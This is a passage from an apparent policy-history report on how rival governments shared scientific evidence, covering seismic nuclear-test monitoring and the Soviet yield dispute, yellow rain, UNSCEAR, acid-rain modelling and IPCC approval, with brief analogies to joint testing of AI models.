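In the first trial, analysts in each country read the arrival time and strength of each signal from their own records and sent the numbers over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system, so everyone else had to trust their readings. In the second, countries also sent full recordings, so foreign scientists could repeat the analysis. The recordings considerably changed the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth, which matter because an event deeper than people can dig cannot be a bomb. The data centres also examined recordings they had requested and found several hundred signals that the original reports had missed.

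The trials also exposed problems at a time when little depended on the results. In 1991, many bulletins arrived late, and about half the stations were in or around Europe. All four centres were supposed to analyse the same incoming data, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). In a treaty dispute, one government might have used such discrepancies to accuse another of dishonesty. The experts treated them as faults to investigate, and the third trial used a single centre. It was in the United States, but scientists from many countries helped to develop and run it.

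The data came mainly from natural earthquakes, which happen every day. Countries can usually exchange earthquake records without revealing much about their weapons. Rival states that want to practise testing AI have no similar natural source of data, although they could start with the same open-weight model.

Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. The total of 170 is about what the experts of 1958 had proposed. When the treaty text was nearly ready, 32 of the primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary stations were running in the third trial, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). Planners had expected to keep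 most of the trial's 90 auxiliary stations, but too many were in North America, Europe and Australia, so they chose sites elsewhere. The trial ended on 20 February 2000, when a permanent data centre in Vienna took over, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

Once governments wanted a ban, the experts' work meant that negotiators could adopt a monitoring system that countries had already tried. But the experts should not be credited with the treaty itself. Governments adopted it 12 years after the experts ran their first big trial, and the Cold War ended in between. Good monitoring has also not been enough to bring the treaty into force. It still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

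Under the treaty, the Vienna centre distributes data and analysis, but each member state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. States can also use their own intelligence to request an inspection, as *Seismology and CTBT Verification* explains. Governments can therefore accept the shared data without giving up their own sources or agreeing in advance to anyone else's verdict.

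### What the network detected in North Korea

The monitoring system run by the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, according to the organisation's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first test, in October 2006, although only about 60% of the system was working. Two weeks later, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. More than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test, in May 2009.

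In February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test, and member states received the data before North Korea announced it. About 55 days later, stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon. North Korea tested twice more in 2016. By then, about 90% of the planned monitoring system was running. The full system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). The stations monitor earthquakes, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactivity.

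The sixth test, on 3 September 2017, was the largest. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that computers detected it with data from 36 seismic stations and initially put its magnitude at 5.8. Within days, analysts had raised the figure to 6.1, using 131 stations, and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres. A weaker event followed eight and a half minutes after the test, and the organisation eventually concluded that it was probably a cavity collapsing. The change in the test's magnitude was larger than the correction to Rainier that had caused so much trouble in 1959. This time, member states expected the first figure to change, because the centre routinely issues automatic results before analysts review them.

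The stations found no radioactivity from the 2017 test. The seismic evidence was consistent with an explosion but could not by itself prove that the explosion was nuclear. North Korea announced all six of its tests, so governments can learn less from them about whether the network would detect a small explosion that a country was trying to hide. In 1959, the American and Soviet experts had argued about whether such explosions could be detected.

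## Measuring together: the dispute over Soviet test yields

Large underground tests were much easier to detect than the small hidden explosions that had worried the experts in 1959. By the 1970s, seismic stations worldwide were recording every big Soviet test, and nobody doubted that each was a nuclear explosion. The American and Soviet governments agreed on the seismic measurements but argued about how powerful some of these explosions were, because a treaty now limited their size.

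### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limits the yield of an underground weapon test (the energy the bomb releases) to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismology had little to do with the choice of limit. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that his delegation left the figure to the two leaders and expected something between 100 and 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the proposed limit after learning overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could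 have monitored any of these limits.

Once both countries had ratified the treaty, each was supposed to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests for each distinct part of its test sites. Seismologists could then have worked out how strongly an explosion of known size shook the ground there. But the United States did not ratify. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban all tests. In the 1980s several senators objected that nobody could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough, and these doubts delayed the exchange of data that might have reduced them.

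The exchange might not have convinced the doubters anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, points out that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude, m_b, from P waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. At each station, they divide the size of the largest early wave by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. They average the results from many stations, then convert this magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

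m_b = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b determines how quickly the magnitude rises with yield. Both a and b depend on the test site. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) quotes values that the Russian geophysicist Vitaly Adushkin published in 1996. For Nevada, a is 3.87 and b is 0.86. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a is 4.45 and b is 0.77.

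Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. With the Semipalatinsk values, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77, or 2.14, which gives a yield of about 140 kilotons, within the legal limit. With the Nevada values, log₁₀ Y is (6.1 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86, or 2.59, which gives about 390 kilotons, far above the limit.

Neither figure is exact. Adushkin fitted his formulas to tests below 150 kilotons, so the Nevada result is an extrapolation. Small errors in magnitude also cause large errors in yield. At Semipalatinsk, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimate by about 35%. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives another formula for the Soviet site, with constants of 4.48 and 0.79, which puts the yield at only about 110 kilotons for the same magnitude.

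The gap between the two sites comes mostly from the rock deep beneath them. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock under the test site absorbs much of the energy of passing P waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the waves lose much less energy. A bomb exploded there therefore produces a stronger seismic signal at a distance than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

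American seismologists had already seen this effect in a 1965 US test on an Alaskan island, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. They could also estimate the gap without Soviet help by comparing P waves with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. When surface waves were equally strong, P waves from Nevada explosions were about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker than those from explosions at the Soviet sites.

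### How the gap became an accusation

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But van der Vink and Paine report that the reviewers recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because they did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

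The United States kept its own values of a and b secret, but Adushkin's show roughly how much half a correction matters. The full correction in this example is 0.35, which the American seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used in the 1980s:

| Treatment of a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 390 kilotons |
| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.175 | 245 kilotons |
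| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.35 | 155 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 140 kilotons |

A low correction makes sense if the worst mistake is to miss a violation, but it is a poor basis for accusing another country because the resulting estimates are deliberately high. The American government increased the correction several times over the next decade, but from 1981 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Soviet government had complaints too, and the Reagan Library holds a draft reply to its diplomatic protest about an American test on 2 April 1985.

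The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty. They argued that if the earlier ones were already at the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it. But the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the pattern had been similar in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its big tests there from the Arctic.

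Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many American tests over it. If both countries were testing up to the limit, random errors would be expected to push some estimates above it. Sykes and colleagues estimated that the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons based on P waves alone, and 150 when surface waves were added for the two tests with such data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. Its conclusion deserves extra weight because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and relied on testing them.

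American officials made matters worse by misdescribing the uncertainty. They said that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But the Soviet Union could not have counted on hiding a 300-kiloton test, which would have had only about one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit. If the errors were random and independent, the chance of two such tests both appearing to comply would have been about one in 1,600. In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of cheating when he told Congress that violations were likely on the grounds that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

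Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated these doubts to delay one. Neither writer was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted a test ban. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so it is not independent support for their view. Still, the study's numbers don't depend on anyone's motives, and its advisers included scientists from the weapons laboratories.

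### Private seismometers near the test sites

On 28 May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The American government had proposed a station at Obninsk, a city near Moscow, in 1979, and the Soviet government had accepted. The United States then backed out because the equipment was covered by its technology export controls, which it had tightened after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

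Scientists from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet leadership endorsed it that same day in the CPSU Central Committee's resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The committee put the academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, in charge of the Soviet team and told the party's propaganda department to publicise the work. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, so it had a clear interest in showing that foreigners could monitor a ban.

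Because of that pause, the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record until February 1987. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons near the test site. Seismometers 200 to 650 km away picked up clear high-frequency signals, which showed that stations inside the country could detect very small explosions. But the explosions were roughly 10,000 times weaker than a test at the treaty limit, so they could not settle how large the disputed tests had been.

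The American half of the project ran into trouble. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) explains that Soviet seismologists could visit the proposed sites around Nevada only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the Reagan administration's preferred measuring system. The Soviets declined, so the NRDC prepared to choose the sites without showing them to its Soviet partners. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even as a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had no hard data from there.

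The project did have some political effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credits its project with influencing that vote, although House and Senate negotiators later dropped the measure. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, goes further. It says that the finding that allegations of Soviet violations were mistaken broke the deadlock in the official talks, and that scientists achieved something politicians could not. This probably gives the scientists too much credit. They helped make foreign instruments on Soviet soil seem normal, but the Soviet leadership had supported the scientists from the start, and the official talks moved forward with an instrument the Reagan administration had chosen.

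### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX measures an explosion from close by. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable to below the bomb's depth. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the intact part of the cable shortens, which indicates the yield because a larger bomb drives the shock wave outward faster.

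Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory fitted a formula to earlier tests. In simplified form, with R as the distance the shock wave has travelled in metres and t as the time in milliseconds, it is:

R = 6.29 × Y^0.175 × t^0.475

After one millisecond, the shock wave has travelled 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton explosion and 15.9 metres from a 200-kiloton one. The difference is less than a metre, so the scientists must know exactly where the second hole runs. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that an error of one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The formula works only during the first few milliseconds, in familiar kinds of rock, and when the shock wave spreads evenly.

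The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within about 30% at Soviet sites. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be about as accurate once scientists had calibrated it with a few explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could measure those yields, and after that the monitoring country would not need to keep sending teams to the test site.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods together. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, each sent scientists to the other's test site to measure one explosion with equipment close to the bomb, while seismic stations recorded it from a distance. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

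In Nevada, several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX on an American bomb. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, whose methods American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The American government said that the test was legal, and it probably was, since both CORRTEX readings were compatible with a yield well below the limit. But the government was excusing its own test with an argument it had resisted when Soviet tests appeared too large.

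The governments said less about the Semipalatinsk explosion. Seismologists later estimated from its P waves that the yield was about 112 kilotons. The American government refused to release the official figure or the yields the Soviets had supplied for five older tests, although Soviet officials had apparently agreed to publication. Independent scientists therefore could not check the data in the way the two governments could.

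Those scientists soon had other evidence, because in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests at Semipalatinsk. For four of the more recent tests, yields estimated from the readings of a seismic station in Norway were within 30% of the published figures. The formula in *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* is based on explosions in several parts of the world, and it hardly changes when the Soviet yields are left out. If the Soviet government had invented its yields, it would have had to make them fit recordings that foreigners already held.

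The joint experiment helped end the accusation but did not directly disprove it, because it measured two new explosions rather than any of the disputed ones. It did help seismologists calibrate the Soviet site better, so they could reassess old recordings as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a government that had been cheating would never have offered this calibration. That is a sensible point, though new Soviet leaders might have been willing to expose their predecessors. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations likely and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit, without admitting that the earlier charge was wrong.

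After the experiment, the two governments negotiated new rules for verifying the treaty, including measurements at the test sites. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The experiment made approval easier by showing that the procedure worked, but relations between the two countries had also improved greatly, and the limit no longer constrained either side much. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, so the new rules came too late to matter much at Soviet sites.

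The experiment also did not advance the larger argument about banning tests. CORRTEX can't reveal a secret test, because it needs weeks of preparation beside a bomb whose location everyone knows. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because talks about CORRTEX used up time that might have gone towards a complete ban. Seismic stations across the Soviet Union would have helped with both problems. Countries in the Group of Scientific Experts later took this approach when they tested a worldwide seismic network.

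### The cost in secrecy

Measuring the yield of a rival's bomb from ten metres away also reveals other information about it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected foreign teams to spend about ten weeks at the test site before each explosion, and they could watch the preparations while they were there. They also had to inspect the outside of the bomb's canister to trust the result, because a large or oddly shaped canister can distort the shock wave. For some experimental weapons, the canister alone could reveal sensitive details of the design. The measuring cable could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and analysing that pulse in detail would show how the bomb worked.

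The Americans dealt with the pulse by designing CORRTEX not to record the sensitive part of the signal, and they could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada be built the same way. They also had to accept limits on canister size, which their weapons laboratories judged manageable for the next few years. Joint tests of AI models would raise a similar secrecy problem, since testers may need access that also reveals how a model works. The Soviet Union gave up more of its usual secrecy, because it admitted foreigners to a closed site and handed over the yields of past tests. Seismic stations required much smaller concessions from both sides, but they could not provide an independent yield to calibrate against.

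### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of another kind of violation. He said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviets were supplying their allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, soon known as yellow rain, and said people fell ill or died afterwards. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 treaty banning biological and toxin weapons.

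The first announcement relied heavily on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found toxins on them, and it later reported toxins in several other samples. American army and British laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the finding. Most of the material had passed through several hands on its way out of the region, so nobody could be sure where it came from or what had happened to it.

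The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where they saw whole colonies defecate in flight and leave showers of yellow spots on the ground. The bees flew so high that people below could easily miss them.

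American officials replied that an attacker might have added pollen to the poison, and that bees could not explain the toxins reported in victims' blood and urine. The first reply is weak because it does not explain why the pollen was already digested. The second is fairer, but it depends on laboratory results that other scientists had trouble reproducing. Later interviews by an American government team also cast doubt on much of the original testimony. Bees are by far the best explanation for the yellow spots, though this does not show that every refugee's account of an attack was false.

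United Nations investigators could not resolve the matter either. They interviewed refugees in Thailand, but the governments of Laos and Cambodia would not let them visit the sites of the alleged attacks. In 1982 they reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence. The treaty on biological weapons had no inspection system that could have forced a resolution.

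Besides access, this dispute differed from the one over nuclear tests in the evidence available. Stations around the world recorded nuclear explosions, and the two governments could arrange new explosions to check their methods. Nobody could repeat an alleged attack, and toxins on a leaf can break down or come naturally from mould. A joint team that arrived quickly could still have collected fresh samples, taken others from places with no reported attacks, and divided both sets among laboratories chosen by each side. The laboratories could then have tested the samples without knowing which were which. Without anything like this, neither government had much reason to accept the other's explanation, and the United States has never withdrawn the charge.

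## Reports that governments approve: radiation, acid rain and climate

In the disputes over test yields and yellow rain, governments made accusations before they looked for ways to settle the facts. Governments have also created standing bodies that assess a problem for decades, whether or not one state has accused another. Three of these bodies included both Cold War blocs, and each gave governments a different amount of control. Scientists chosen by their governments wrote the United Nations reports on radiation. The European treaty on air pollution relied on shared measurements and, later, a shared computer model. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

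### The radiation committee

In December 1955, the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). American, Soviet and British bomb tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and nobody knew how much harm it would do. The committee's 15 member countries included the United States, Britain, France and Canada from one bloc, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia from the other, and India, Sweden and Egypt, which belonged to neither. Each government sent a scientist to represent it. The first full session took place in March 1956, according to *UNSCEAR*, an article by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

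The General Assembly asked the committee to assess radiation but gave it no power to regulate. Velasco and colleagues credit this division with preserving trust in the committee through periods of political tension. The committee estimates doses and their effects, and bodies such as the IAEA use the estimates to set safety standards. A government could therefore accept a figure for fallout without conceding that it had to stop testing. But the committee can't weigh the benefits of a technology against its dangers, and it depends on others to act on its findings.

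The division came under strain in 1958, over the committee's first major report. The Soviet delegation wanted the committee to conclude that nuclear tests should stop at once. Most members refused, because that was a decision for governments. In June the committee unanimously approved a text stating that every step to reduce people's exposure to radiation would benefit their health. The text listed ending contamination from nuclear explosions and avoiding unnecessary medical exposure among these steps, but added that controlling these sources involved decisions outside the committee's scope. Both the Soviet Union and the United States had therefore accepted that less fallout would be better for health, though the Soviet Union could quote the first part of the text and the United States the second.

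The members also left open whether radiation below a certain dose could cause leukaemia. Some researchers thought it could not, while others thought that every dose added a little risk. The report gave estimates for both assumptions, which was honest but let a government that wanted to keep testing choose the lower estimate. In a United Nations debate later that year, one delegation argued that the committee should continue at least as long as the tests did, because scientists had not had enough time to study the effects of radiation on life.

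The reports were probably one of several influences on the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United Nations Information Service credits them with laying the treaty's scientific grounds, and the treaty did ban the tests that spread the most fallout. But the public was already afraid of fallout, and governments left out underground tests mainly because they could not agree on inspections. The committee's meetings were also one place where governments exchanged information, according to Yasuhito Sasaki, who later chaired the committee. He said governments were at first "very hesitant to talk about radiation".

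### Acid rain across the Iron Curtain

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain, which kills fish, strips nutrients from forest soils and corrodes stone buildings. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, points out that any attempt to reduce acid rain in 1980s Europe required agreement between East and West.

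Countries from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. It set no numerical limits, but its members took part in a common monitoring programme called EMEP. Stations across Europe sampled air and rain by agreed methods, and a Norwegian institute sent identical samples to national laboratories to check that they got the same results. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated how much of each country's pollution came down in the others, so neither bloc had to rely entirely on the other's calculations.

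In 1985, 21 countries agreed to reduce sulphur pollution by at least 30% by 1993. Each could apply the cut either to its total emissions or to the amount that crossed its borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union, which could comply by cleaning up plants near its western border. The 30% figure was a political choice and was not based on where the sulphur landed or how much damage it did there.

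IIASA offered negotiators a way to do so. American and Soviet scientific academies had helped found the institute in 1972 so that researchers from both blocs could work on common problems. The Reagan administration ended government support for American membership in the early 1980s, but a private academy took over, so American scientists could stay involved. *Acid Rain*, a history of the institute's work on the problem, describes how researchers there developed a computer model called RAINS in 1984. Users could choose a country's energy plans and pollution controls and see the environmental effects the model predicted.

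The basic calculation is simple. If E₁ is the sulphur that country 1 emits in a year and a₁ is the share of it that lands on a particular area, then the total amount D landing on that area is:

D = a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + … + B

The sum includes every country, and B is sulphur that the model can't trace to any of them. Researchers compared D with the area's critical load, the most its soils and lakes can absorb without lasting damage. The model could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that would bring D down to a chosen target.

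Suppose that 10% of country A's sulphur emissions and 30% of country B's land on the same forest, and that cutting a tonne of emissions costs $1,000 in A and $1,500 in B. Keeping one tonne off the forest then costs $10,000 through cuts in A but only $5,000 through cuts in B. The cheapest plan therefore starts with cuts in B, even though each tonne costs more to cut there, rather than with a uniform 30% cut in both countries.

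Negotiators used this kind of reasoning for a new sulphur protocol in 1994, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP)*. They aimed to close 60% of the gap between the pollution each area received in 1990 and its critical load. An area that received ten units and could absorb four would have a target of 6.4. Countries with different geography and industries therefore received different limits, which they might have found hard to accept without a common method.

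IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and claims that a later agreement on several pollutants "could not have been negotiated" without a model like it. IIASA has an obvious interest in saying so. Countries reached the 1985 agreement without the model, and by 1994 the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Economic change in eastern Europe had made pre-1989 energy forecasts useless, so researchers had to redo their calculations. Several governments also agreed to weaker or later cuts than the model's results supported. The model was probably useful because any delegation could change the assumptions and see the results, which made it easier to trust than a rival's finished answer.

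### How the IPCC produces a report

IPCC authors assess published research and do not take measurements or run a common model. Governments help to shape the process from the beginning, when they decide whether to commission a report. Officials, academics and observers then hold a scoping meeting to draft an outline, which governments must approve. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on her observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, found that disputes can start at this stage. Some governments have opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines, for example, because oil-producing countries wanted to direct attention elsewhere.

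Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that the process involved 782 authors, 66,000 scientific articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

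Authors use standard terms for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%). Sceptical governments can then challenge a specific rating, such as "high confidence" instead of "medium", and the authors have to point to the evidence for it.

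In the last step, governments approve the summary line by line. They also accept the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not go through its wording (IPCC, 2024).

In De Pryck's account of the approval session, delegates usually meet for a week and go through the summary on a screen, while authors on the podium judge whether each proposed change matches the underlying research. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the chair may send them to a corner for a "huddle". If many object, they form a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which may meet for days. Governments that still disagree can record their objection in a footnote or in the minutes, or everyone can agree to delete the sentence.

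The authors have some bargaining power, because a summary they disowned would embarrass everyone. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 report. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day. But the authors also need governments to approve something at the end of the week, which gives the delegates bargaining power too.

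### What changes during approval

American and Soviet delegates both tried to soften the IPCC's first overall report in 1990. According to *The Politics of Approval*, the Americans wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, while the Soviets wanted extra caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

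In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve a summary of the evidence that people were changing the climate. The draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's account, in which delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected and the argument over the word lasted two days. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were the main objectors. The approved sentence reads, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

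"Appreciable" implies that the influence is large enough to matter, while "discernible" means only that scientists can detect it. The governments had accepted an explanation but weakened what the sentence implied about its size. This was a reasonable description of the evidence in 1995, which was better at showing that people had some influence than at showing how much. It also gave later reports a starting point:

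| Year | Approved finding on human influence | Probability the term stood for |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "Discernible" | None given |
| 2001 | "Likely" to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | "Very likely" to have caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of that warming | 95–100% |
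| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that people have warmed the planet | Stated as fact |

Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters took part in this process throughout. They could delay stronger wording but could not prevent it as the evidence improved.

After the Madrid meeting, the authors edited the underlying chapter to match the summary and reflect the comments they had received. In 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the review process. The authors had followed the rules, but critics could easily make changes after the meeting look suspicious. IPCC rules now allow substantive edits after acceptance only if they are needed for consistency with the summary, and require a written list of them.

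In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to reduce emissions. The draft contained graphs that grouped countries by region or income. The income groupings showed emissions rising rapidly in countries such as China, which the UN climate convention classed as developing and exempted from binding cuts. A new climate agreement was due in Paris the following year, and several governments feared that the graphs would affect what others expected of them. They had the graphs removed without having to show that the data were wrong. The graphs stayed in the full report, which the same governments accepted.

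Governments also cut much of the text on international cooperation. The economist Robert Stavins, a leading author of that chapter, described the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). In *Understanding the IPCC*, a later post for Resources, he wrote that governments had removed passages because of conflicts with national positions, without questioning their scientific validity. He told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that about 75% of his text had been cut. He signed off on the rest because he feared that refusing would cause the whole summary to fail.

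### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

Such stories come mostly from frustrated authors, so the texts themselves are a useful check. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. The Berlin summary grew by 27% but lost three figures and ten panels showing emissions by country group.

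The researchers also counted words in passages that had caused political arguments. These examples come from the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014:

| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 |
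| Box on the climate convention's goal of avoiding dangerous change | 156 | 0 |

The passage on cooperation shrank by 66%, a little less than Stavins remembered. Governments mostly expanded findings about the climate and removed material directly related to their negotiations. One exception was another summary in the same assessment, which kept its own box on dangerous change. That box grew by a third.

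The researchers classified all 886 revisions to the summary on the effects of climate change by purpose. The summary's authors had made about two-thirds of them before the approval session, in response to written comments, mostly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes during the session more often concerned relevance to policy, extra examples or emphasis, and may have mattered most to governments.

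These results need some caution because Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had helped lead the work on that summary, and the team itself judged the purpose of each revision. Word counts also can't show whether a longer sentence is stronger or weaker. Field told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the approved text was entirely consistent with the science, but admitted that some statements became "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements".

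*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, based partly on an IPCC author's experience, argues that repeated review may make reports harder to read because authors avoid clear statements that might attract criticism. But Mach and colleagues found that half of the summaries became easier to read and half became harder, on a standard measure based on word and sentence length. That measure can't detect vagueness, so the result doesn't fully answer the complaint.

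Approval may also correct an imbalance among the authors. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 60% of those who drafted the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and 34% came from the United States, Germany and Britain alone. In the approval session, developing countries can challenge how richer countries' scientists have framed the problem. They could see the income graphs as an attempt to shift responsibility for emissions onto countries that were still poor. A body that wants both the United States and China to accept its reports can't dismiss such objections as interference, even when they lead to the removal of accurate data.

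### Governments that back away

In October 2018, governments approved a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, which they had requested when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The Trump administration also approved it, but added a statement to the minutes that approval did not mean "endorsement of all of the findings and key messages". At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a text that would "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck, the four countries worried that others would use the report to demand stronger action. The conference eventually welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

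The four governments disputed a single verb because of what it might imply for policy, and did not try to reopen the approved findings one by one. This suggests that line-by-line approval makes a report's contents harder to attack but does not oblige anyone to act on them, or even to welcome them.

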